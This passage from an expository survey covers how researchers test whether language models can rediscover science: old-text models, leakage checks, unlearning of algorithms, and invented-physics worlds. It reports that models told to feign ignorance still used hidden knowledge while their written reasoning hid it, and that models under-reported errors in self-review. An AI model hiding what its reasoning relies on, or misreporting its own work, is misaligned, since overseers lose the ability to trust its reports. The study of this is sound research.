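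### Modern software in the preparation

According to *Introducing talkie*, text-recognition models insert modern facts because they predict text as well as read it. Where the page is unclear, they fill in whatever seems likely based on the modern writing they learned from.

Kocur tried to correct 20 passages from the scanned Polish texts by hand. Nine could not be corrected, for example because the software had mixed two columns together line by line. A modern recognition model would probably produce fluent sentences for such a page, and nobody could tell from the text alone which ones it had made up.

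Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach the model to answer questions. To limit this, Luo and colleagues allowed the answers in TypewriterLM's training examples to use only words from an old passage and a short list of common words. An answer based on an 1890 passage about the ether can use "ether" and "wave" but not "photon". They wrote the first 1,000 examples this way, using questions that Claude Opus supplied and people checked. They then trained TypewriterLM to write questions itself and produced another 287,860 examples. A modern model still chose which of these to keep, so modern preferences can affect the selection, though they can't add words to the answers.

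*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), a study of models with recent cutoffs for use in economics, describes a looser method. The developers took modern instruction data and had a small OpenAI model remove the examples that depend on a particular time. Most examples passed, because they concern formatting, mathematics or code. This makes sense for economics, where the worry is that a model will learn how a company's shares did the following year. It would be a bad filter for a discovery test, because its instructions target facts that could become outdated. They treat a fact about a software release as safe because it won't change. By that standard, the statement that light comes in units of energy would also be safe.

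Modern models also act as judges during post-training. In Talkie's case, the Claude judge's average rating of its answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A smaller, earlier version of Talkie wrote in listicles after this stage, a format uncommon in 1930. That change was easy to spot, but it would be very difficult to notice if a judge had made the model slightly more willing to doubt the ether.

### What people kept and scanned

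Some hindsight gets in even when the training data contains no later documents. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that surviving texts over-represent people who could write and had connections to institutions, and that scanning and selection can make this bias worse. Four fifths of the Polish collection comes from one library in Kraków, so it reflects what that library bought and later chose to scan.

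Evans's point that people preserve what they care about applies to scanning too. A library with a limited budget for scanning its physics books from the 1890s will probably choose Lorentz and Maxwell before physicists whose ether theories have been forgotten. A model trained on those scans would have less to sort through than a physicist of the time. None of the tests below would detect this selection.

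Cleaning also removes text that a model may need for physics. To get rid of garbled text, Kocur dropped lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic, but those lines contained 52% of all the digits in the files. Luo and colleagues discard fragments with a high proportion of symbols or capital letters. These rules work well for newspapers and novels, but they probably delete many tables of measurements and equations, which are the evidence a model would need to find a new law.

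### Surprisal and the jump at the cutoff

The usual way to check a finished model is to measure its surprisal at descriptions of dated events, in bits per byte. The calculation is the one Evans proposed for measuring originality. Suppose a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰. Then

−log₂(2⁻¹²⁰) / 100 = 120 / 100 = 1.2 bits per byte

Most software uses the natural logarithm instead, which gives about 83.2 here. Dividing that by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it back to 120 bits. Models split text into tokens differently, but dividing the total by the sentence's length in bytes makes their scores comparable, because the probability of the whole sentence doesn't depend on where the splits fall.

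A model trained on text about an event should give descriptions of it a higher probability, and so a lower surprisal. If surprisal stays low for events before the cutoff and jumps for events after it, the model probably didn't learn much about the later ones. A jump from 1.2 to 1.6 bits per byte makes a 100-byte sentence about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times less probable under the model.

The comparison needs a modern model as a control, because descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict. Kocur's largest model, with 349 million parameters, scored 0.89 bits per byte on sentences containing words from before the cutoff and 3.95 on sentences containing later words. A modern Polish model scored 1.39 and 1.26 on the same two sets. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, Kocur's model answered 1896 and described a building that collapsed and killed a crown prince.

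However, the method measures surprise at words much better than surprise at ideas. In Kocur's model, the Polish for "Second World War" had a surprisal of only 0.73 bits per byte, because all its words were ordinary in 1900. The abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, NKWD, had a surprisal of 8.17. The sentence "light is made of separate parts" also consists of old words, so its surprisal would be weak evidence of whether the model had learned the idea from a later book.

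### TypewriterLM's two tests

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM with a set of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. For the surprisal test, they gave each model an event's description and year and measured the surprisal of that text. For the recall test, they asked the model whether it knew about the event and, if so, what it was and when it happened.

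They first removed 196 events whose descriptions gave away a year. Of the rest, they kept only the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date correctly and explain. The same model judged the answers. The strict standard required the correct year and a correct detail beyond the description in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

All the models in the table had gone through post-training except TimeCapsuleLLM, which only continues text. Mr. Chatterbox is a 340-million-parameter model trained on British books from the Victorian era. Surprisal is in bits per byte, and recall is the percentage of events.

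| Model | Text up to | Surprisal before cutoff | Surprisal after cutoff | Strict recall before | Relaxed recall before | Relaxed recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

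Surprisal rises after the cutoff for every historical model. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the modern control, it stays roughly flat over the centuries and falls slightly for recent events. This is good evidence that the cutoffs are real, at least approximately.

TimeCapsuleLLM's low recall of events after its cutoff is weaker evidence against leaks, as it was for GPT-1900, because the model recalls almost nothing from before 1875 either. Leaks therefore become easier to find as models improve. Talkie and TypewriterLM, which remember earlier events best, also have the most detected leaks.

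The test can miss a lot of later knowledge. Talkie's strict recall after the cutoff was zero out of 1,025 events, but its developers know that it has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. When they asked who was president in 1936 and which important laws he signed, Talkie named Roosevelt, the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. It could have guessed Roosevelt's name, since newspapers were already discussing him as a candidate in 1930, but it could not have guessed the names of the laws.

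Talkie dated the second and third laws to 1935, though Congress passed both in 1933. An answer like that would not count as a leak under the strict standard, even though it obviously comes from later text. Results can also change from run to run. In an earlier run of Luo and colleagues' test, Talkie correctly said that the New Deal began in 1933, but there were no strict leaks in the published run.

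We can use the relaxed scores to roughly guess how many events leaked. Talkie's score of 0.9% is about nine events. If it recalled leaked events as often as it recalls events from before 1931, about 17 would have leaked. But leaked events probably appear in far fewer documents than earlier ones, so Talkie may recall them less often. If it recalled only 5% of them, about 180 would have leaked. Some of the nine may also be lucky guesses, so the true number could be lower than either estimate.

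### Lüshi-1840: a ramp instead of a step

Liu's rebuilt model, Lüshi-1840, has 983 million parameters and learned from 12,262 books. In October 2026 Liu reported a more careful version of the surprisal test, using the annals from a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals cover 1645 to 1911 year by year, so the events change while the type of text stays much the same.

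Liu divided the model's surprisal at each passage by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, to allow for passages that are hard for any model. The ratio rose 38%, from 0.96 for events up to 1820 to 1.33 for events after 1840. For four other modern general-purpose models, the same ratio changed by 1% or less.

But the ratio rose gradually, with no jump at 1840. It was 0.88 for the 1770s, 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. The rise starts decades before the cutoff because people write history after it happens, so a book written before 1840 can contain a full account of 1780 but rarely one of 1835. For example, the court records that dominate the model's Qing material stop in 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's records until 1856.

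Liu tested this explanation by training three smaller models on different collections. One learned from the same text as Lüshi-1840, and another from that text plus 34 million characters of later material, mostly court records, which increased the amount of text by only 2.7%. The two models' scores stayed within about 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s, then separated in the 1820s, where the added records begin. With the additions, the rise across the cutoff fell from 33% to 16%. This is strong evidence that the curve depends on which years the sources cover, and that the cutoff date affects the curve only through the sources.

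The ramp makes surprisal curves hard to interpret. A rise before the cutoff doesn't mean the dates are wrong, and a gentle rise after it could come from thin coverage or from leaked text. A rising curve also doesn't show that a model lacks modern training. Liu tested an early version of SikuGPT, which other developers made by further training a model of modern Chinese text on an eighteenth-century imperial library, and its curve also started to rise in the 1820s.

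Talkie's curve for the New York Times events was also gradual, with the clearest rise decades after the cutoff. One possible explanation that doesn't involve leakage is that the 1930s were much like the 1920s, with many of the same politicians, countries and technologies. Leaked text about Roosevelt and World War II would also make the 1930s and 1940s less surprising to the model. We can't tell from the curve alone how much each contributed.

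The effect is probably larger for Lüshi-1840 than for Talkie, because Talkie's training text includes many newspapers, which report events within days. But a relativity test might still be affected, because only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text is from its collection of scientific papers, and most of the rest is books, which discuss new physics years later. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have good coverage of the physics of 1890 but very little of the physics of 1910, which it would need most.

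### Could a small leak spoil a discovery test?

A model that has read a 1920s lecture on relativity could still fail on all 1,744 of Luo and colleagues' events, because very few of them concern physics.

Averaging surprisal also hides small leaks. If a decade has 100 events with an average surprisal of 1.6, a leak that lowers one event from 1.6 to 1.1 reduces the average by only 0.005, which is too little to notice. Liu's results are consistent with this. Adding 2.7% more text clearly changed the curve, but none of Liu's tests would detect the late material known to remain in Lüshi-1840.

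A tiny percentage can also be a lot of text. Kocur is certain that 0.04% of the Polish collection is too late. The same share of Talkie's training text would be about 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books. An encyclopedia article explaining relativity needs only a few thousand tokens.

It is less clear how much a few leaked pages would help. A single paragraph would probably not let a model recite Einstein's theory, but a discovery test may not require reliable recall. The prompt already points to the right problem, the model gets many attempts, and a judge who knows the answer picks the best one. If a model with no leaked text suggested light quanta in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and a leaked paragraph raised this to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would rise from about 10% to 63%. Asking the model about historical events would not reveal the difference.

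Searching the training text for the target discovery would be a more direct check. Kocur has released the full Polish collection, so anyone can search it, but outsiders can't search Talkie's. A search would catch words such as "photon", which dates from the 1920s, but it could miss an explanation of the same idea in older terms. Testers can also ask the model for details that nobody could deduce, as Liu did with the reign names. For general relativity, they could ask which astronomers led the 1919 eclipse expeditions that tested it. A correct answer would prove a leak, but a wrong one would be only weak evidence against one, for the same reason that low recall is.

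The best approach might be to leak the answer on purpose. A developer could train two copies of a model, add a few pages about the target to the training text of one, and see whether that copy did better on the discovery test. Repeating this with different amounts would show how much leaked text it takes to change the result. Liu's experiment with the court records has a similar design, and each of its small models took about four hours to train on a single graphics processor. A model that small is unlikely to make progress in physics with or without the extra pages, so a discovery test would need models at least as large as Talkie, which would cost much more to train.

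## Making a modern model do without the answer: unlearning, disguise and invented laws

Models trained only on old text are still weak, and modern ones have already learned about every famous discovery. To test modern models, researchers have tried telling them to ignore what they know, training them to forget it, rewording problems to look unfamiliar, and asking about invented laws of physics.

### Telling the model that it is 1911

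The simplest method is to tell the model to use only what people knew before some date. This works fairly well when the question is directly about what the model should ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested it on three models. A model told that its cutoff is around 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The models answered as instructed on about 82.5% of questions about facts and 70.0% of those about word meanings.

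It succeeded on only 19.2% of questions that later events affected indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 hadn't happened yet. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to identify the pandemic's effect on the answer without a cue. A test of whether a model can rediscover relativity has the same difficulty, because the prompt wouldn't mention the theory.

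Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71%, against about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from prompting models to recall information first. But a model that answers "2020" because nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the pandemic is using its knowledge of the pandemic to act ignorant. A discovery test has to measure what the model would come up with without that knowledge.

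A more sensitive test can detect small effects of knowledge a model has been told to ignore. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. For 201 of the questions, the outcome came before the end of every model's training text, and for the other 276 it came after. Each forecast was scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap in scores between them.

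To check whether the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues looked at questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training text stopped but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have known about. This is good evidence that the advantage came from memory.

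Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. More than 98% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, and the reasoning models, whose written reasoning looked cleanest, had the larger gaps. A modern model playing a physicist of 1911 could likewise avoid every modern term and still lean towards the right theory. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, which Li and colleagues attribute to the heavy coverage of events such as elections. The problem is therefore probably worse for relativity, which is among the most heavily covered ideas in physics.

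### Removing a result and asking for it back

Unlearning tries to change the model itself. Researchers developed it mainly to delete private data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions from trained models. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, an August 2025 position paper without experiments, suggested using it to test discovery. (Ablation means removing part of a system to find out what the part did.)

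The tester picks a result, such as a theorem, and removes from the model what Yang calls its forget-closure, which includes every statement and proof of the theorem, paraphrases of them, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of reasoning that would let the model reconstruct it. The tester then checks for leftover knowledge by asking indirect questions, examining the model's internal activity, and training it a little more to see whether the knowledge comes back. Finally, the model gets the axioms and some tools and has to derive the theorem, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of its formal proof. This would avoid a weakness of Hla's experiment with pre-1900 text, where a modern language model did the scoring.

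The closure is hard to define, though. In mathematics the theorem follows from the axioms, so a tester who removed everything that leads to it would leave the model nothing to start from. The tester has to choose what to leave in, and that choice determines how hard the rediscovery is. For special relativity, the tester would again have to decide whether to leave in Lorentz's equations of 1904.

Yang's own example shows how easily a hint gets in. Yang proposes to make a model forget the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a phrase in a long text without starting over after each mismatch. The model would then derive a fast search method from first principles, "e.g., reasoning about prefix functions". But the prefix function is the main idea of KMP. It is a table of overlaps within the phrase. Suppose the phrase is "ababac" and the first five letters match but the sixth doesn't.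 The last three matching letters, "aba", are also the first three letters of the phrase, so the search can carry on from the phrase's fourth letter.

### Twenty algorithms, forgotten one at a time

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried the proposal on 20 algorithms, including KMP, in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They used three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (a version that answers without long reasoning) and Google's Gemma-4-12B. They trained a separate copy of each model to forget each algorithm, 60 copies in all.

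The training rewards ignorance. To forget Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest routes, the model answers 40 to 60 questions such as "What is Dijkstra's algorithm?", 16 times each. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives an answer 1 if it is readable and reveals nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. As in Hla's reinforcement learning, answers that beat the typical score become more likely, but here the size of each answer's advantage also depends on how much the 16 scores vary:

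advantage = (score − average of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

If 4 of the 16 answers score 1, their advantage is about 1.7 and that of the others is about −0.6. At the start, however, the model knows the algorithm and every answer scores 0, so there is nothing to reinforce. To get round this, Zhao and colleagues trained the model on about 3,000 examples of replies professing ignorance of the algorithm. They replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, which encouraged the original model to reply that it had never heard of it, and then put the real name back.

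They also made the model begin its answers to the forgetting questions with "Okay, I remember it", so that it couldn't succeed just by learning to open with a refusal. To protect its other abilities, they kept training it on its original answers to about 20,000 ordinary maths and coding questions.

To check whether the models had forgotten the algorithms, they asked roughly 50 more questions per algorithm. On average, 96.0% of answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed no knowledge of the algorithm, compared with 94.0% from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90.0% from Gemma. These figures may be slightly too high, because the judge was told to count unclear cases as forgotten.

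In the recovery phase, the model gets a programming task, a required speed and a request to invent a method. It can run Python code and submit solutions over up to 20 rounds. After a failed submission, the same unlearned model, acting as a verifier, explains what went wrong without giving a solution. To be accepted, a program must pass every test within a time limit based on a reference program. Zhao and colleagues also read every accepted program to rule out lucky passes. Each model made 128 attempts at each algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step explanation in plain language.

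### What came back

Without a hint, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in an average of 80.7% of attempts before unlearning and 30.1% afterwards. The average fell from 38.0% to 6.6% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 80.3% to 35.2% for Gemma. The table lists the 11 algorithms that at least one model recovered without a hint. Difficulty is the rating, from 1 to 8, that the programming-contest site Luogu gives to a standard problem for each algorithm.

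| Algorithm | What it does | Level | Qwen Thinking (%) | Qwen Instruct (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list | 2 | 96.1 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| DAG | shortest routes in a network without loops | 2 | 70.3 | 28.1 | 93.8 |
| Gray | lists binary codes so that neighbours differ in one digit | 2 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| BFS | shortest routes when all links are equally long | 2 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 31.2 |
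| Euclid | greatest common divisor | 2 | 37.5 | 1.6 | 37.5 |
| Huffman | most compact code for a set of symbols | 3 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 99.2 |
| Union-Find | keeps track of which items belong together | 3 | 96.9 | 10.2 | 81.2 |
| Floyd-Warshall | shortest routes between all pairs of points | 3 | 42.2 | 0.8 | 96.9 |
| Dijkstra | shortest routes from one point | 3 | 55.5 | 8.6 | 88.3 |
| Bellman-Ford | the same, allowing negative lengths | 3 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 34.4 |
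| Prim | cheapest set of links joining every point | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

No model recovered the other nine: Moore's majority vote, KMP, Hierholzer, Manacher, Stoer-Wagner, Pollard's rho, the Hungarian algorithm, the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform and Strassen's matrix multiplication. Zero successes in 128 attempts is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that a model's success rate is below about 2.3%, since a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

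The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 for difficulty and none of the six rated 4 to 7. The remaining two have no rating. The ratings measure how hard it is for contestants to solve a problem, and many contestants will have already learned the algorithm, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how hard the algorithm is to invent.

Moore's majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list, is the exception among the easy algorithms. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adding 1 for each match and subtracting 1 for each other item. Whenever the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. The majority item always ends up as the candidate because there aren't enough other items to cancel it out. None of the three models found this method, although the program takes only a few lines.

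One of Gemma's programs did use a different method, picking 64 positions in the list and counting how often the item at each one occurred. If the positions were truly random, this would miss the majority item less than once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. But the program generated the positions from a fixed starting number, so someone could construct a list that makes it fail, and Zhao and colleagues rejected it.

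More rounds of feedback did not help Qwen3-4B-Thinking recover more of the 20 algorithms. It recovered 10 with no verifier, with its own feedback and with feedback from the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although its average recovery rate rose from 20.5% to 30.1% and 36.6% respectively. Without feedback, its answers got shorter from round to round and it sometimes gave up, which Zhao and colleagues call "thought collapse". Whether an attempt succeeds seems to depend mostly on its first idea.

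### Dijkstra's algorithm, before and after

Dijkstra's algorithm gives every point in a network a provisional distance from the start. It repeatedly picks the unfinished point with the smallest provisional distance, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to its neighbours. In the prompt's example, point 1 links to point 2 (length 10) and point 3 (length 5), point 3 links to point 2 (length 2) and point 5 (length 9), point 2 links to point 4 (length 1), and point 5 links to point 4 (length 4).

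Starting from point 1, the algorithm picks point 3 first, because it is 5 away and point 2 is 10 away. Going through point 3 cuts the distance to point 2 from 10 to 7 and gives point 5 a distance of 14. The algorithm picks point 2 next, which gives point 4 a distance of 8. The last two picks don't change any distances. Each pick is safe because lengths are never negative, so a detour through a more distant point can't be shorter.

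The method requested in the prompt should take about N² + M steps for N points and M links. This is a considerable clue, because scanning all N points N times and looking at each link once takes that many steps. The older Bellman-Ford method goes through every link up to N − 1 times. With 1,000 points and a million links, that is about a billion steps instead of two million.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the task every time before unlearning and in 55.5% of attempts afterwards. In one successful run, it first gave up, then submitted a program that treated every link as having length 1, and then tried Bellman-Ford, which was too slow. In the fourth round it wrote that it could reach the required speed "if we don't use a heap" and scanned the unprocessed points instead. The usual textbook version of Dijkstra's algorithm uses a heap, a data structure that keeps the smallest item on top, so the remark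 sounds more like adapting a remembered method than inventing one.

In a failed run, the same model considered processing points in order of current distance with a priority queue, which is how Dijkstra's algorithm works. It dropped the idea, writing "But that's for Prim's algorithm", and went back to Bellman-Ford. By round 20 it was suggesting that the problem statement contained a mistake.

The forgetting stage may have caused that error. The judge's instructions for Dijkstra were to score 0 for any answer that suggested a priority queue or Prim's algorithm for shortest routes, so the model may have learned to believe, or at least to say, that those tools are for something else.

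### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent. Their reasoning is presumably that unlearning leaves some knowledge behind, and that the model would do no better without it. This holds only if unlearning does not damage the model in other ways.

Some knowledge clearly remained after unlearning. Dijkstra's algorithm had the lowest forgetting rate of the 20 algorithms in all three models, between 72% and 82%, so 18% to 28% of the answers still showed some knowledge of it. Each copy was made to forget only one algorithm, so the copy without Dijkstra's still had Prim's, which differs mainly in choosing the shortest next link instead of the smallest total distance.

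Gemma also solved the Dijkstra task more often after unlearning (88.3%) than before (52.3%). Perhaps the original Gemma recalled the heap version, which is too slow for networks with very many links, while the unlearned one had to reason about the speed requirement. Whatever the cause, success on the task was not a simple measure of recall of Dijkstra's algorithm.

There is also evidence that unlearning damaged the model. Gemma's average score on a set of competition maths problems fell from 82.2% to 68.0%. The copy that forgot the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform fell to 45.6% and the one that forgot the Hungarian algorithm to 53.3%, and both are among the nine failures. The training also discouraged the model from rederiving the algorithm, which is what the recovery phase asks for, because the judge gave 0 to any answer containing the algorithm's core idea, even one presented "as a fresh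 derivation". Zhao and colleagues kept the programming tasks out of the forgetting stage to reduce this risk, but a habit of avoiding an idea in conversation could carry over to code.

The step-by-step hints remove the need to invent anything, so a model that still fails has some other problem. They raised the average recovery rate to 72.5% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 73.2% for Gemma, close to the 79.3% and 84.3% that the original models reached with the same hints. General hints raised the averages to only 38.8% and 40.5%. Results varied widely around these averages. The table shows success with step-by-step hints on the nine algorithms that no model recovered alone.

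| Algorithm | Qwen Thinking, unlearned (%) | Qwen Thinking, original (%) | Gemma, unlearned (%) | Gemma, original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore vote | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 |
| KMP | 56.2 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Pollard's rho | 75.0 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 |
| Inverse Burrows-Wheeler | 100.0 | 96.1 | 48.4 | 57.8 |
| Strassen | 25.0 | 38.3 | 88.3 | 62.5 |
| Hungarian | 24.2 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 78.9 |
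| Manacher | 31.2 | 99.2 | 15.6 | 93.8 |
| Stoer-Wagner | 22.7 | 75.8 | 6.2 | 93.0 |
| Hierholzer | 4.7 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 71.1 |

The first four failures look like real failures to find an idea, because both models could usually or often write the program once they had the method. Strassen's algorithm belongs with them for Gemma. Its case is striking because the required speed, n to the power log₂ 7, gives away that the method uses seven multiplications where the obvious one uses eight. (Qwen3-4B-Thinking couldn't solve the Strassen task without hints even before unlearning, so its later failure tells us nothing.)

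The last four rows are different because the models may have failed for reasons unrelated to inventiveness. An unlearned Gemma follows full instructions for Manacher's algorithm only 15.6% of the time, against 93.8% for the original, so it would probably fail to invent the algorithm however inventive it was. The original models could fill gaps in the instructions from memory, so the comparison exaggerates the damage, but the difference is too large to ignore. About five of the nine failures therefore support the conclusion that models have limited ability to invent.

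Even with the hint experiments, the successes may depend on leftover knowledge, since a hint may also revive a memory that the training only suppressed. Yang's check with a little extra training would help. Zhao and colleagues suggest a comparison with a model trained from scratch without the algorithm, which would settle the question for small models. They also unlearned each algorithm only once per model, so the variation between runs is unknown.

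### Blocking only the name

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name without changing what the models knew. They collected the tokens that began any mention of it, including misspellings and the names of other algorithms, and set the probability of those tokens to zero at every step. They added two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and gave no hints.

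Average success fell from 80.7% to 57.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 80.3% to 48.9% for Gemma-4-12B. The larger models fell from 93.8% to 75.9% and from 98.6% to 77.8%. These are relative drops of 19% to 39%. On Stoer-Wagner, an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, both smaller models went from succeeding in most attempts to failing in all of them. In one failed attempt, Qwen's first program considered only cuts that separate a single point from the rest.

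The models evidently relied on the name to recall the method. Some of the drop has another cause, because the blocked tokens for Dijkstra include the single letters "d" and "f" and the words "Success" and "War", which a model might use for other purposes. The same blocking lowered scores on general coding and maths tests by 3.7 and 6.0 points, compared with an average of 23.2 points on the algorithms, so most of the effect probably comes from losing the name.

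### Rewording the discovery

Another approach is to remove the tell-tale words from the question. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without their technical terms and asks a model to reconstruct the solution. This resembles Qin and Simon's laboratory experiment, which gave people Kepler's figures without telling them that the figures described planets.

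Disguising a discovery hides it much less well from a language model than from a person. Suppose a puzzle describes a program that reads a sentence one word at a time, is slow, and loses track of words that are far apart, and asks for a better design. A model that has learned thousands of explanations of the transformer will probably make the connection, because those explanations usually begin with the same problems. Whoever writes the puzzle also has to know the solution to decide which problems to mention. A model may solve a disguised puzzle because it recognised the discovery at once, or fail because it didn't. Testers could ask the model afterwards which known discovery the puzzle resembles, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can use knowledge that it doesn't mention.

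### Laws that nobody has written down

If a tester invents the law, no training text can contain it. For *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual forces. The model places test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their positions and speeds with 5% noise. After a limited number of rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion.

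The choice of experiments matters a great deal. In some worlds, for example, distance screens the force. In the standard three-dimensional version of such a law, the force is weaker than Newton's by the factor

(1 + r/λ) e^(−r/λ)

where r is the distance and λ is the range of the force. At a tenth of the range the factor is 0.995, and a model that only tests nearby particles will find Newton's law. At five times the range it is 0.04.

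To pass, the program must predict new trajectories with a normalised error below 0.1, and a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, must score the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 against a human-written rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models, passing 26.4% of worlds in one attempt and 50.0% in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, although its predictions were more accurate. The best open model, Qwen3.5, passed 4.5% and 9.1%.

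If every world were equally hard, a model with a 26.4% chance per attempt would pass about 78% of them within five attempts. Claude passed only 50%, so some worlds were apparently beyond its reach, much as extra feedback didn't let Qwen recover new algorithms. The hard worlds had hidden structure, such as invisible particles, several kinds of particle or an extra dimension. The models must have learned a lot about dark matter and extra dimensions from modern physics, but they didn't apply those concepts here.

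Wiemann and colleagues score explanations as well as predictions because scientists can fit data without understanding it, and they cite Lorentz's equations as an example. GPT-5.5 seems to have done this. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds while its predictions continued to improve, which suggests it settled on a law early and kept adjusting the numbers.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) cites Hassabis's 1911 test and tries to separate the steps it would require. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 10 to 12 observations of an unfamiliar world, written in everyday language. They had to find rules, restate them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work. Each step took place in a fresh session that received only the written output of earlier steps.

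In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart stops the moment you stop pushing it. Another follows Aristotle's physics, and a third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World, where they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount because they slipped back into ordinary physics. A model could make the same kind of error in the cart world, where a steady push for twice as long moves the cart twice as far, instead of four times as far as in ours. If it used ordinary physics, it would correctly predict that the cart goes further but get the distance wrong.

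The reviews were also poor, with the model reporting no errors in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one. The cart world is less novel than it looks, because teachers often describe Aristotle's mistake as thinking that force is proportional to speed.

Both studies tell the model that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed that help in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026), which brings their study closer to testing whether a machine can find its own problems. They put 12 models in a simulated room of balls and boxes, with no task and no warning that the physics might be odd. One of the 15 scenes used ordinary physics, and each of the others had one altered law. In one of the altered scenes, a force drives a red ball north, but pushing any object pauses it for ten time steps.

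A model's report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of runs but never supported it properly. When Yang and colleagues told Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. In the red-ball scene, Astra saw the ball start moving unexpectedly and set aside its planned tests to investigate, while Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for claiming altered laws or making other unsupported claims. The judge was also an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so a check by another company's model would make Astra's lead more convincing.

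### No Einstein to compare with

Testing models on invented laws solves the problem of memory, but there is no human discoverer to compare them with. We know the evidence available by 1915 was enough to reach general relativity because Einstein did it, and historians can say roughly how long it took him and which colleagues failed. We have no such record for a simulated world with a screened force. A model might fail because the permitted experiments were too few for anyone to succeed, and if it passes, we can't say how long a good physicist would have needed.

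Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are unusual but not truly novel. The simulated worlds also contain no mistaken measurements like Kaufmann's and no literature full of rival theories, and they usually have only one thing to explain.

Physics students could supply part of the missing comparison. They could explore the same worlds with the same number of experiments, much as Qin and Simon's participants worked with Kepler's numbers, and their pass rate could be compared with the 26.4%. Students would also be a fairly natural control for Zhang's test, because they too know ordinary physics and can fall back on it.

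## Cutoffs in the recent past: deep learning and discoveries made after training

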